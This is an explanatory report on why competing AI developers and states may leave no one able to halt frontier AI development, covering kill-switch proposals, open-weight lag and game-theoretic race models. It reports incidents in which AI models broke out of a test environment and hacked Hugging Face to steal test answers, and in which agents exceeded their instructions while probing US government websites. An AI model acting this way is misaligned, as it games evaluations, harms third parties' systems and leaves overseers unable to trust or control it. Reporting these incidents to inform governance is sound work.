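# Fragmented AI development: why competing states and companies may leave no one in control

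## What would it mean for nobody to control AI development?

Advanced artificial intelligence comes mostly from competing private companies in competing countries. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American. Chinese companies are not far behind, and they publish many of their models for anyone to download. Each company answers to its managers and owners and to the law of the places where it does business. No company, government or international organisation has authority over all of them. Some researchers in AI governance (the study of how societies decide which AI to build, and on what terms) argue that this will last, because market competition and conflicting national rules will keep anyone from taking control.

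A frontier model is an AI model that ranks among the most capable in existence at a given time. Frontier developers are the companies and laboratories that train these models. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, meaning chips and the data-centre capacity to run them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) puts the requirement at many thousands of advanced chips. Many proposals for controlling AI begin with chips because they are physical objects that a government can count and perhaps withhold.

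Many frontier developers keep their models on servers they control and let customers send in requests. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it and pass it on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of such models as a shared international problem because their risks cross borders, release is irreversible, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

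### What a controlling actor could do

"Control" is a vague word, and it helps to replace it with things one could check. A controlling actor is a company, state or international body that can stop, redirect or set binding conditions on frontier AI development everywhere it happens. In practice that means the power to:

- stop a training run
- block the release of a finished model
- withdraw a model that people already use
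- compel developers to disclose what they have built and what has gone wrong
- do all of this to rivals as well as to itself.

OpenAI shows how much control an actor can have without meeting that definition. In July 2026 the company disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted one of the models, an unreleased research prototype, and cut off its own researchers' access to it, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The company also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, according to OpenAI's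 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

A second halt came in September. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI was by then reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. Training resumed on 1 October after eleven days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

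So OpenAI's managers can stop a training run, shelve a model, switch off one that customers use through the company's servers, and demand an explanation from their own staff. They have no such power over other companies. If Anthropic or Google had been training something more dangerous in the last week of September, OpenAI could only have asked them to stop.

The US government comes closer to controlling AI development. Nolan reports that export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of use for several weeks in mid-2026, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. A bill introduced that July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would go further. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), it would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical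 means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm. This would give the government real control, but only over companies within reach of American law, so it could not shut down a data centre in Shanghai. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for domestic regulation, likewise distinguishes pacing AI within the United States from pacing it internationally.

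The other powers may depend on disclosure, which looks like the mildest of them, because an authority cannot halt a training run it doesn't know about. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI had connected the activity with its own testing. In September the AI evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website, which OpenAI had not confirmed when Condon wrote. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI argues in a comment reprinted by the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that voters and policymakers cannot decide how fast AI should go if they don't know how fast it is going.

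Nobody, including the developer, can withdraw a model once its weights are public. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes the capacity to restrict training from the capacities to restrict inference (running a finished model) and post-training (refining a model after its main training). It argues that if dangerous systems already exist, governance has to concentrate on inference. An authority that could stop every large training run in the world might therefore still lack control over models already in circulation.

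Controlling AI development "everywhere it happens" would not require a world government, because only a few places produce frontier models. Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, thinks a commitment by the United States and China, plus any other countries they could sway, would be enough to begin with. More parties would have to take part if more countries and companies became able to train frontier models, and fewer if that number fell.

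### Three claims that often run together

People who say that nobody controls AI may mean that nobody controls the field of developers, that nobody controls some particular AI system, or that there are no rules. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another. The argument about fragmented development concerns only the first claim.

Control of a particular system is first a technical matter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. It uses "loss of control scenario" only for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The Hugging Face break-in was a lapse in control of a system, but it fell well short of that scenario because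 OpenAI could still shut the model down. It would have been the same lapse if OpenAI had been the only AI company. Conversely, a hundred rival developers could each fully control their own models while no one had any control over the developers as a group. Competition may well make lapses more likely, but that causal claim needs its own evidence.

AI development is already subject to some rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's models under both California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the European Union's AI Act. In September 2026, the sponsors of what they called the three strongest state-level frontier AI laws in the US signed *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Companies also write rules for themselves. Bengio and colleagues count twelve that published or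 updated a safety framework in 2025, which is a policy on how a company will manage risks as its models become more capable. They add that most risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to turn parts of it into law.

All of this can be true while nobody controls the field. OpenAI must follow rules set by California and the European Union, but neither government can stop a training run at a developer that does no business in its territory. More rules of this type would cover more companies in more places, but there might still be no one with authority over all of them.

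### Singletons, multipolar worlds and fragmentation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the opposite case a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

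The idea of a singleton is broader than world government. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that no one could thwart. Bostrom also allows for a singleton without a capital city or a ruler, in which all sufficiently advanced societies come to hold the same basic values, or in which a moral code spreads because everyone benefits from following and enforcing it. A singleton can also contain many different people and groups pursuing their own ends, much as a liberal state does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom's first example of such a problem is a dangerous arms race.

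In discussions of AI, a unipolar world is one where a single actor holds decisive power over the technology, and a multipolar world is one where several do. *Multipolar Scenarios*, by Raemon and Dakara, defines multipolar scenarios more loosely, as those in which no single AI or agent takes over the world.

Someone could control AI development even in a multipolar world, because a controlling actor needs authority over only that technology. Several great powers could stay independent, distrust each other on most subjects, and still set up a body that inspects data centres and can order a halt. Barnett and Scher describe two ways of getting control of the whole field. One is an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for an internationally coordinated halt. The other is a US national project that wins unilateral control of AI development worldwide. They call the present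 arrangement "Light-Touch" and have seen no credible account of how it could stay stable, partly because they expect governments to step in as AI becomes militarily and economically important. If they are right, the absence of control is unlikely to last. Bostrom also thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, though "eventually" in that essay can mean a very long time.

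Fragmentation describes rules and institutions, whereas "multipolar" describes the distribution of power. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, define fragmentation as "a patchwork of international organisations and institutions" that deal with the same issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. Centralisation puts an issue under the authority of one umbrella body. Most subjects lie somewhere between the two. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization and environmental policy is much less so, but neither is run by a world government. Cihon, Maas and Kemp found a long list of bodies with some involvement in AI, including the International Labour Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. Many of these had patchy membership, were not created to deal with AI, and had no effective way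 to enforce rules.

Cihon and colleagues intend their definition to be neutral. A patchwork can organise itself, and they see costs as well as benefits in replacing it with a central body. Other writers now also apply the word "fragmentation" to national and regional regulation. *Fragmentation in AI governance is the new normal*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, says the debate moved in 2025 from the ideal of international coherence to the reality of fragmented regulation. In this wider sense, fragmentation means that many bodies make decisions or rules on one subject, with different scope, members and content, and none has authority over the others.

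### The argument in steps

Much of the case appears in compressed form in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, in case the world needs them. Laid out in full, the argument runs:

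1. Many developers can build frontier models, or models close to the frontier.
2. Competition punishes restraint, so a developer that slows down alone loses ground to those that do not.
3. Governments are reluctant to bind their own firms, for fear of losing ground to other countries.
4. The rules that governments do make stop at their borders.
5. No agreement or institution above the governments fills the gap.
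6. Therefore there is no controlling actor, and none is likely to appear while the first five steps hold.

The letter states the second step outright and extends it to countries, saying that each is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. It is nearly as explicit about the fifth, saying that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds to the first by reporting that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap and carrying advanced capabilities beyond the control of any one company or government. President Trump illustrated the third in September, when he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. That same week, Condon reports, Trump had agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers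 and coordinate on safety, which is a start, though far short of creating a body that could order a halt.

Each step can fail separately, with different results. If one developer pulled so far ahead that the others no longer mattered, that developer or its government might become the controlling actor. A state could also become the controlling actor if its rules reached every developer, for example because they all needed its chips or customers. The EU's AI Act already reaches an American company, so rules can extend beyond borders to some extent. And if Washington and Beijing set up a joint authority with real powers over the developers that matter, that authority would be a controlling actor even if competition remained fierce.

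The claims about competition and reluctant governments work differently, because even if one of them were false, there would still be no one in control. If companies have more room for restraint than the letter implies, as OpenAI's two halts might suggest, the field would have less need for someone in charge but would still have no one. If every government tightly controlled its own firms, the governments would still have to agree with one another. These two claims matter because they explain why the lack of control can be expected to last. They are not fully independent, since both rest on a fear of falling behind rivals, and good evidence that this fear is exaggerated would weaken both.

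## Who decides today which AI systems are built and released?

The case for lasting fragmentation rests on the claim that many developers can build frontier or near-frontier models. In late 2026, about ten companies can: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Amazon in the United States, and Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Three of them, all American, are clearly ahead of the rest. Chip makers, cloud companies, investors and governments can help or hinder a developer's plans, but they seldom choose what it trains. According to Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, private companies make the most consequential decisions about AI, except in China, whose laboratories it calls state-directed.

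### What a developer decides alone

A developer decides what to train, on which data and for how long, and then whether to release the result, to whom and at what price. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that Google gave selected partners its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September 2026 and opened it to the public on 13 October. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers in October and published the weights on 4 November. Both companies appear to have set their own timetables. American officials overrode OpenAI's plans by delaying the rollout of GPT-5.6, but such interventions are still unusual.

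Chinese developers, rather than the state, may be deciding how their models are released. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish the weights of their leading models. Alibaba has published some of its Qwen models but kept others, such as Qwen3-Max, on its own servers, according to a list compiled by Epoch AI. If Beijing were making these choices, the policy would probably be more uniform. Beijing could presumably still overrule any of the four companies.

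The table below ranks six developers on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index combines nine tests and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The Chinese scores date from October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index. The American scores come from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published on 17 November.

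| Developer | Country | Model | Index score | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2 | first, above 62 | closed |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | closed |
| Google | US | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | closed |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | published |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 32 | published |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | published |

Meta's Muse Wonder Full model beat every rival on one of the nine tests in October, but no Meta model was among the overall leaders.

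Many companies can stay close to the leaders partly because repeating an advance takes much less compute than making it first. Three models on Epoch AI's list have nearly equal scores on its own capability scale. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that OpenAI used about 7 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, released a month later. Moonshot used about 6 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, less than a tenth of the GPT-5 figure. Epoch AI labels the two American numbers speculative, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but other observers have seen the same pattern. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, judged that Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, competed with Anthropic and OpenAI on "far, far fewer resources".

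### The gap between first and second

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with a score of 174. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is a sizeable lead, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, differ by eight. But the lead lasted only about a week. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that by 17 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was roughly level with Fable 5.2 at the top of the index.

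Readers can probably ignore a one-point gap on the index but trust a three-point gap. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 169 in October, but Epoch AI's newer statistical method gives Astra a 72% chance of being the more capable model. The same method gives Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which had scored 166.

Artificial Analysis also ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second in mid-November, with Google two points behind OpenAI. Three weeks earlier that gap had been seven points, so the order below first place also changes quickly.

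Which AI model ranks first can depend on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra ahead on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, but thought it poor at software engineering. In an earlier comparison, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led overall and in mathematics, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was better at software engineering. In the October version of the Intelligence Index, five developers, including Moonshot, each had the best model on at least one test.

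None of this covers models that a company has trained but not shown to anyone outside. The real gap between the top developers could be wider than their public models suggest, or a developer that appears to be behind could be ahead.

### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It counts from the first date on which a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score to the date on which the developer published the open model's weights. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

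A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although the model itself had not changed. Reports of a two-month lag and a three-month lag can therefore both be correct for the same model if they were written on different dates.

Averages over many models are somewhat higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months since January, up from its October 2025 estimate of three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. This gap is larger than Epoch AI's, even though Mozilla campaigns for open source and might be expected to find a smaller one. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which looks back much as Raschka does, gives 3.4 months for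 mid-2026, with extremes of 2.2 and 9.8 months over the years.

The estimated lag of open models grows again when the test questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared eight private benchmarks with nine public ones and found a lag of 8–10 months on the private set and 4–6 months on the public set. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises a model's score without making it more capable in general.

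Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores show how much the choice of tests matters. At launch it scored 55 on the old Intelligence Index, as Willison noted, above GPT-6 Astra and three points behind the leader. Within a week Artificial Analysis had changed the tests, and 60% of the new index used private questions or held-out answers. The model then scored 46, twelve points behind the leader. Leaked questions may not explain the whole drop. The gap was widest on a hard general examination and on scientific research tasks, so the new index may test more of what open models are bad at.

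Old tests also distort the comparison, because once every good model gets nearly full marks, the scores show almost no gap even if some models are better than others. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, deals with this by using different tests for each era and scoring every model relative to the best of its time. By that method, Meta's Llama 2 scored 40 when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76, and by December 2024 DeepSeek V3 was within two points of GPT-4o.

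For someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, open models' lag in specific skills matters more than their average lag. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between two OpenAI models released in March and April 2026, although some of the scores come from only a few tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that open models trailed by 4–7 months in offensive cyber skills, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. AISI's later tests fit that range. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model performed about as well as one that Anthropic released in June.

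The published figures range from about two to about ten months. Roughly half a year seems a fair working figure for dangerous skills. Raschka's figure of 64 days is accurate for what it measures, but it is based on a general score for one unusually strong release.

### Why nobody can take weights back

A closed model stays on its developer's servers, so the developer can switch it off, block a customer or add a filter overnight. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone who downloads them has a complete copy that will keep working even if the developer deletes the original and changes the licence. Other companies also sell access to these models. Epoch AI, for example, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 through Together. Both hosts are American companies, and Fireworks customers could keep using Kimi even if Moonshot closed.

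Once a developer releases a model's weights, users can also remove its safeguards. Some safeguards are filters that the developer runs alongside the model, and users can run their own copy without them. In other cases, the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, and users can undo this with further training.

Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August 2026, according to the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). Bogaart and colleagues describe experiments in which Epoch AI's researchers later gave the model security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. Working offline and without human help, GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The developer of a closed model could respond by blocking such requests. Z.ai can hold back its next model, but it cannot change the copies of GLM-5.3 that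 other people have.

Publishing a model's weights also has benefits, and AISI lists private hosting and safety research among them. An open-weight model is easier for a regulator to inspect, because a government institute can download it without asking the developer. But one company can make the decision to publish for everyone, and neither that company nor its government can reverse it later. Mozilla reports that American politicians debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have applied only to future releases.

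### Suppliers, investors and governments

NVIDIA designs most of the chips that frontier developers compete for, TSMC manufactures them, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out much of the capacity. These companies decide how much to build and which customers to supply first. This gives them considerable power when chips are scarce, and a government might make use of it, but a supplier doesn't normally choose what its customers train or approve what they release. Some suppliers also develop models. Google has its own chips, runs a cloud business and trains Gemini, so it depends less on outside suppliers than Anthropic or OpenAI do. Amazon now publishes a model of its own.

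Investors decide whether a developer can afford its next training run. Their influence should grow as runs become more expensive, and Chatham House cites a projection by OpenAI's chief executive that a future frontier model could need $100 billion. But an investor who withholds money from one developer cannot stop another investor from funding its rival. A shareholding also gives no right to approve a release unless it comes with control of the board.

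The US government can stop an American company's release, as it did for a few weeks with Anthropic's Fable 5, and China's government can presumably do the same to Moonshot. The European Union sets conditions for selling models in its market. AISI can test models and publish what it finds, but for closed models it needs the developer's cooperation. Governments elsewhere decide much less. Chatham House describes developing countries as mostly dependent on American or Chinese technology, and more interested in access to it than in writing their own rules.

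### Public and private money

Chatham House illustrates the weakness of regulators by comparing their funding with the spending of the largest cloud companies. Industry estimates put those companies' capital spending at $527 billion in 2026. The EU has about €1 billion for implementing and enforcing its AI Act, and the UK committed £100 million over two years when it announced what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. On these figures, the companies' 2026 spending would be more than 400 times the EU sum and about 8,000 times the UK's average annual commitment.

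The sums measure different things, however. The $527 billion is a forecast of worldwide spending on data centre buildings and equipment, which will also be used for work other than AI, such as storing photographs and running payroll software. The British figure dates from three years earlier, when developers were spending far less. The European figure is the most doubtful, because the European Commission has used the same number, €1 billion a year, for its planned investment in AI through its research programmes. That money is for developing AI, so Chatham House's figure may not be an enforcement budget.

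Even if all three numbers were exact, a regulator doesn't have to outspend the companies it regulates. Aviation authorities can ground an aircraft even though they have far less money than airlines, and American officials delayed GPT-5.6 without needing a data centre.

According to Chatham House, regulators mostly lack the compute and technical staff to evaluate frontier models independently, so they depend on what developers report or on access that developers grant voluntarily. An official with full legal power to stop a training run may therefore have to rely on the company for evidence that would justify doing so. More public money would help regulators do their own evaluations.

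### Oligopoly, crowd or two blocs?

A few companies build the frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were nearly level at the top in November, and the best Chinese model was well behind them on the newest tests. Interconnects counted four substantive providers of closed models in its review of 2025.

The open-weight field is much more crowded. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open models, only 23 of which outperformed every earlier open model. Interconnects adds that users concentrate on a few models. The field arguably has a handful of leaders, most of them Chinese. Far more people can run and modify the models than build them, and nobody keeps a list of those people.

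AI chips come closest to being split between two national blocs, though the split is very unequal. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Models don't fit this split, because the companies inside each country don't act together. Anthropic and OpenAI spent the autumn overtaking each other, and American hosting companies sell access to Chinese models.

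To stop the next frontier model, an authority would at present need power over three companies, all under American jurisdiction. But if open-weight models keep trailing frontier models by about half a year, stopping those three would delay the spread of today's abilities only until a company such as Moonshot caught up. To prevent that spread, the authority would need power over about ten companies in two countries.

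## Why might rivals all race when each would rather go slower?

About ten companies can build models at or near the frontier, and some of their leaders have said the pace worries them. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had made enough progress on monitoring its models, or on alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Later that month OpenAI halted training for eleven days, but by mid-November it had released another frontier model.

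Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can explain why rivals race when each would rather go slower, even if no one is lying or foolish. The explanation is a race dynamic, in which each competitor takes less care than it would like because it would otherwise fall behind its rivals.

### Two games that look alike

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose either to pace their work so that safety research can keep up, or to race. The numbers below show how much each developer values each outcome, with A's value first.

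| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between two rivals, A and B. If B goes slower, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by going slower too. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by going slower. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by going slower. Promises don't help, because A gains by racing even if it is sure B will keep its word.

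The reward for racing while the other developer paces could fall from 4 to 2 while the other payoffs stay the same. Perhaps both developers come to think that winning is worth less if it brings a serious risk of catastrophe.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters need each other to catch a stag but either can catch a hare alone. A should now pace if B paces and race if B races. Two outcomes are stable, one where both developers pace and one where both race, and both developers prefer the first.

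In the assurance game, A should pace if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to pace. If q is the probability that B will pace, pacing is worth 3q to A and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, which is less than 3q when q is more than one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, pacing is still worth 3q but racing is worth 1 + 3q, so racing is better by one point whatever A believes about B.

In an assurance game, trust and information can be enough. If A and B can inspect each other's data centres and see that both are pacing, neither has a reason to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections alone would achieve nothing. An enforcer with power over both developers would have to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty of more than one point for racing. A national government could do this for two companies in its own country, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026)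 points out that regulating a race to the bottom is hard beyond a state's borders.

It is not obvious which game AI developers are playing. The two games differ only in what A would do if it knew that B was pacing, and complaints about competitive pressure are weak evidence of that. Axios called the developers' situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because any company that slows down alone risks defeat, but that is true in both tables, where A gets 0 if it paces while B races.

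Anthropic has at least talked as if it were in an assurance game. Felstead (2026), writing on the legal site Lawfare, says that the company's June essay on AI that designs its own successors raised the possibility of a pause and linked a pause to systems for verifying what its peers were doing. This is fairly weak evidence, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to believe that it will slow down if they do. Felstead adds that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent a coordinated pause. American companies might therefore need the government's permission even if they sincerely wanted to reassure one another.

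*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma among many players if each does better by racing whatever the others do, and all would be better off if everyone held back. These conditions matter because rivalry can also be modelled as a stag hunt. Dasdan notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed rivalry between states both ways in 1978. Dasdan also scores AI governance as a harder coordination problem than climate change or nuclear weapons, but the scores come from applying a rule of thumb to Dasdan's own assessments.

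### How a close rival reduces safety

In the tables, racing is all or nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets each team pick a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

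A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between them the lead. The leader chooses a safety level s. The follower then has two options:

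- It can overtake, by cutting its own safety to just below s − lead. It wins, and its AI works with a probability of about s − lead, so that is also its expected payoff.
- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth s × (1 − e) to the follower.

The follower holds back as long as s × (1 − e) is at least s − lead, which simplifies to s ≤ lead ÷ e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it sets its safety level, s, to the lead divided by the enmity, e, or to 1 if the result is more than 1, as in the paper's formula.

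With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 at an enmity of 0.5, the follower could win by choosing 0.4. It would do so because its expected payoff would be 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it held back.

When enmity is 0.5, an enforceable rule requiring total safety would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. Greater enmity makes the race more dangerous, but it also gives the follower less reason to accept such a rule. At an enmity of 1, the follower has no reason to accept it because it gets nothing either way.

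Armstrong and colleagues then let capabilities vary at random and work out the average risk. The table applies their formulas to one case, in which enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

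More teams usually mean more risk, because the leader is likely to have someone close behind. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and adding teams makes a weak one less likely to win.

More surprisingly, knowing where rivals stand can make a race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about its position chooses a level of safety suited to an average race, but a leader that can see a rival just behind it has to take risks to stay ahead. By this reasoning, the AI industry of late 2026 is in a bad position, because three companies are nearly level and independent testers publish their scores. However, the formula cannot be used to calculate the danger, because nobody knows how to measure a lead in units of safety.

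### What if the winner doesn't take everything?

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race with one winner, in which a losing team benefits only if it is happy for its rival to succeed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats the value of arriving first as adjustable. In Gan's model, three laboratories decide how much compute to use to make AI more capable during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all of them. Otherwise, one laboratory wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a laboratory's chances of winning it.

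| Case | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Same, but an early arrival helps half as much | 29 months | 49% |
| Same, but an early arrival doesn't help at all | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule on research for all three | 69 months | 6% |
| Two laboratories racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 15 months | 81% |

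The laboratories race because each counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and each hopes to take the prize from the others. Together, these reasons lead a racing laboratory to accept an extra month of delay only if it adds about 33 times as much safety as a common rule would require. Most of that difference comes from the hope of winning the prize.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then chose the strength of the contest so that three laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The figures are therefore not forecasts, and we can't use the model to judge whether real companies race this hard. It does show that the outcome depends heavily on how much is at stake in coming first, even if the loser gets something.

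Gan also finds that the race would end if every laboratory shared all its discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But actual open releases come late and leave out a good deal. They also reach rivals abroad, which is not included in the model.

The incentive to race depends partly on how much coming first is worth. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives reasons to doubt that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage: Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely, and the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes the size of the winner's advantage in a model of two states. A state that wins safely receives a payoff of 1, and a state that loses safely receives 1 minus that advantage. If the advantage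 is small, losing safely is almost as good as winning safely, and self-interest alone could lead both states to prefer a moratorium.

Coming first can even be a disadvantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies sometimes wait too long to deploy a technology because they hope to learn from a rival's experiments. It also finds that a race to the bottom is more likely when the companies' technologies are similar. Frontier models seem fairly similar, so the incentive to wait may not do much to prevent a race.

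Rivals may also keep racing when the prize isn't worth winning. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety while trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. They find that above a certain number of companies, all of them keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a company that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

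Models differ on what one company can achieve by slowing down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect a company's credible commitment to safety to make its competitors slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals' reactions depend on the size of the prize. If the prize is small compared with what each company has anyway, a slight slowdown by one makes the others speed up. Even when rivals do slow down, they match only part of the slowdown, so one company acting alone achieves much less than a rule for everyone.

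### Is safety only a cost?

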